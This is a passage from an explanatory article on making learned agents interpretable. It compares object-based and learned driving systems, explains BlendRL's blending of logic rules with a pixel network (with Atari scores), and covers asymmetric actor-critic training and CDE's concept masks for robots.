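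Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since higher safety standards favour a company with a long head start, but it also has a substantial safety record. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. That estimate applies to the whole system. Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, so even a fair comparison of their accident rates wouldn't isolate the effect of listing objects. Axios considers the debate unsettled.

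The two sides are also more similar than they sound. Waymo's planner receives learned vectors as well as explicit objects, and Understanding AI suspects that training rather than a programmer determines what each object's vector contains. Like the slots described earlier, such vectors are organised by object but have no named entries. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a separate "safety expert" component, although the company has published little about it.

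### Mixing rules with a neural network

A designer can also keep readable rules for the part of a task that the features describe well and leave the rest to a network that sees pixels. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, trained both kinds of policy together and combined them as

π = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z),

where x is the stack of screen images, z is the list of objects, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. GPT-4o wrote the logic rules and the conditions they test, and training set the weight of each rule.

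In Kangaroo, readable rules also set β. They favour the network when a monkey or a falling coconut is close to the player, and the logic policy when nothing is around. The logic policy handles the route with rules such as "go right if the ladder is to the right and on the same floor". The researchers deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, so the network had to learn this.

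The table shows human-normalized scores on the three games tested. PPO and DQN learned from pixels, and the next three methods used readable policies.

| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | SCoBots | INTERPRETER | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26% | 98% | 112% | 150% | 64% | 474% |
| Seaquest | 15% | 61% | −4% | 52% | 21% | 95% |
| Donkey Kong | 28% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 25% | 48% |

BlendRL did best in all three games, but the pixel agents were again weak baselines. The PPO agents in the HackAtari tests, which trained for much longer, came close to BlendRL's result in Kangaroo. BlendRL's advantage over NUDGE, the purely logical policy, is better evidence that some skills are hard to express as rules. NUDGE did about as badly as random play in Seaquest and Donkey Kong, where the player must constantly aim or dodge.

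The drawback is that the rules explain only part of what the agent does. Suppose a monkey is close and β, the weight on the network, is 0.8. The logic policy gives climbing a probability of 0.9 and punching 0, while the network gives climbing 0.1 and punching 0.7. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for climbing and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for punching. A reader of the logic rules would expect the kangaroo to climb, but it will probably punch.

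A reader can at least see from the rules for β when the network is in control. Shindo and colleagues explain the network's own choices with importance maps, the kind of explanation that failed to reveal the shortcut in Pong. The network also takes over when the player is in danger, which is when a person would most want to know the reason for an action.

BlendRL doesn't fully solve the problem of unlisted objects either. If an enemy approached that the extractor had no class for, the condition "nothing around" would still be true, and the agent would rely on its logic rules just when it needed the network. A second network could set β from the pixels instead, but in Kangaroo and Seaquest the agents did better with readable blending rules.

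### Features used only in training

Some methods use named features to help an agent learn and then remove them. The camera-based robots and the champion-level racing car in the previous section learned this way, with exact measurements for the critic and images for the policy (the "actor"). Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic method. After each step, the critic computes

A = r + γV(z′) − V(z),

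where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and z and z′ are the measurements before and after the step. If A is positive, the step went better than expected, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the same action when it sees a similar image. For example, a robot may push a cube one centimetre closer to its target. The change might be barely visible to the camera, but the critic has the cube's coordinates and can credit the push immediately.

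The designer discards the critic after training, so the finished robot needs no feature extractor. If the critic's feature list omits something, such as a fence, its estimates become less accurate, but the policy can still detect the fence from raw sensor input. However, the finished policy is harder for people to understand because it uses no named features.

CDE, the exploration method that learns from a vision-language model's concepts, keeps a little more generality because a new task needs only a short description. Its concept is a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the object the robot has to handle. Given "Open the microwave door", GPT-4 named the microwave door handle as the object, and a segmentation system marked it in images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

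The policy's extra reward is its error in redrawing the mask, so the robot seeks views of the object that it can't yet reproduce. Mao and colleagues compared this with feeding the mask directly to the policy. When they corrupted the masks until only 25% of each was accurate, CDE still succeeded at least 70% of the time in every task, while success with direct input fell as low as 30%. A policy that receives a wrong mask as input has to act on it, whereas CDE's policy can still use the camera image.

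The segmentation system's masks were sometimes almost entirely wrong. On a knob-turning task, the average overlap between its masks and the true ones was 0.7% of their combined area. CDE still did better than the other methods on this task. With masks that poor, the policy probably learned little about what the knob looks like, and the extra reward may have helped mainly by encouraging the robot to explore.

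After training, the policy no longer needs the segmentation system, but it still predicts a mask. The mask's only direct effect on the policy's actions is to select one of two vectors. If the mask contains at least a small number of pixels (20, for example), the policy uses a vector for "object visible", and otherwise it uses one for "object not visible". A person can therefore look at the mask to check whether the policy is treating the handle as visible, but if it is and the robot still pushes when it should pull, the mask doesn't explain why.
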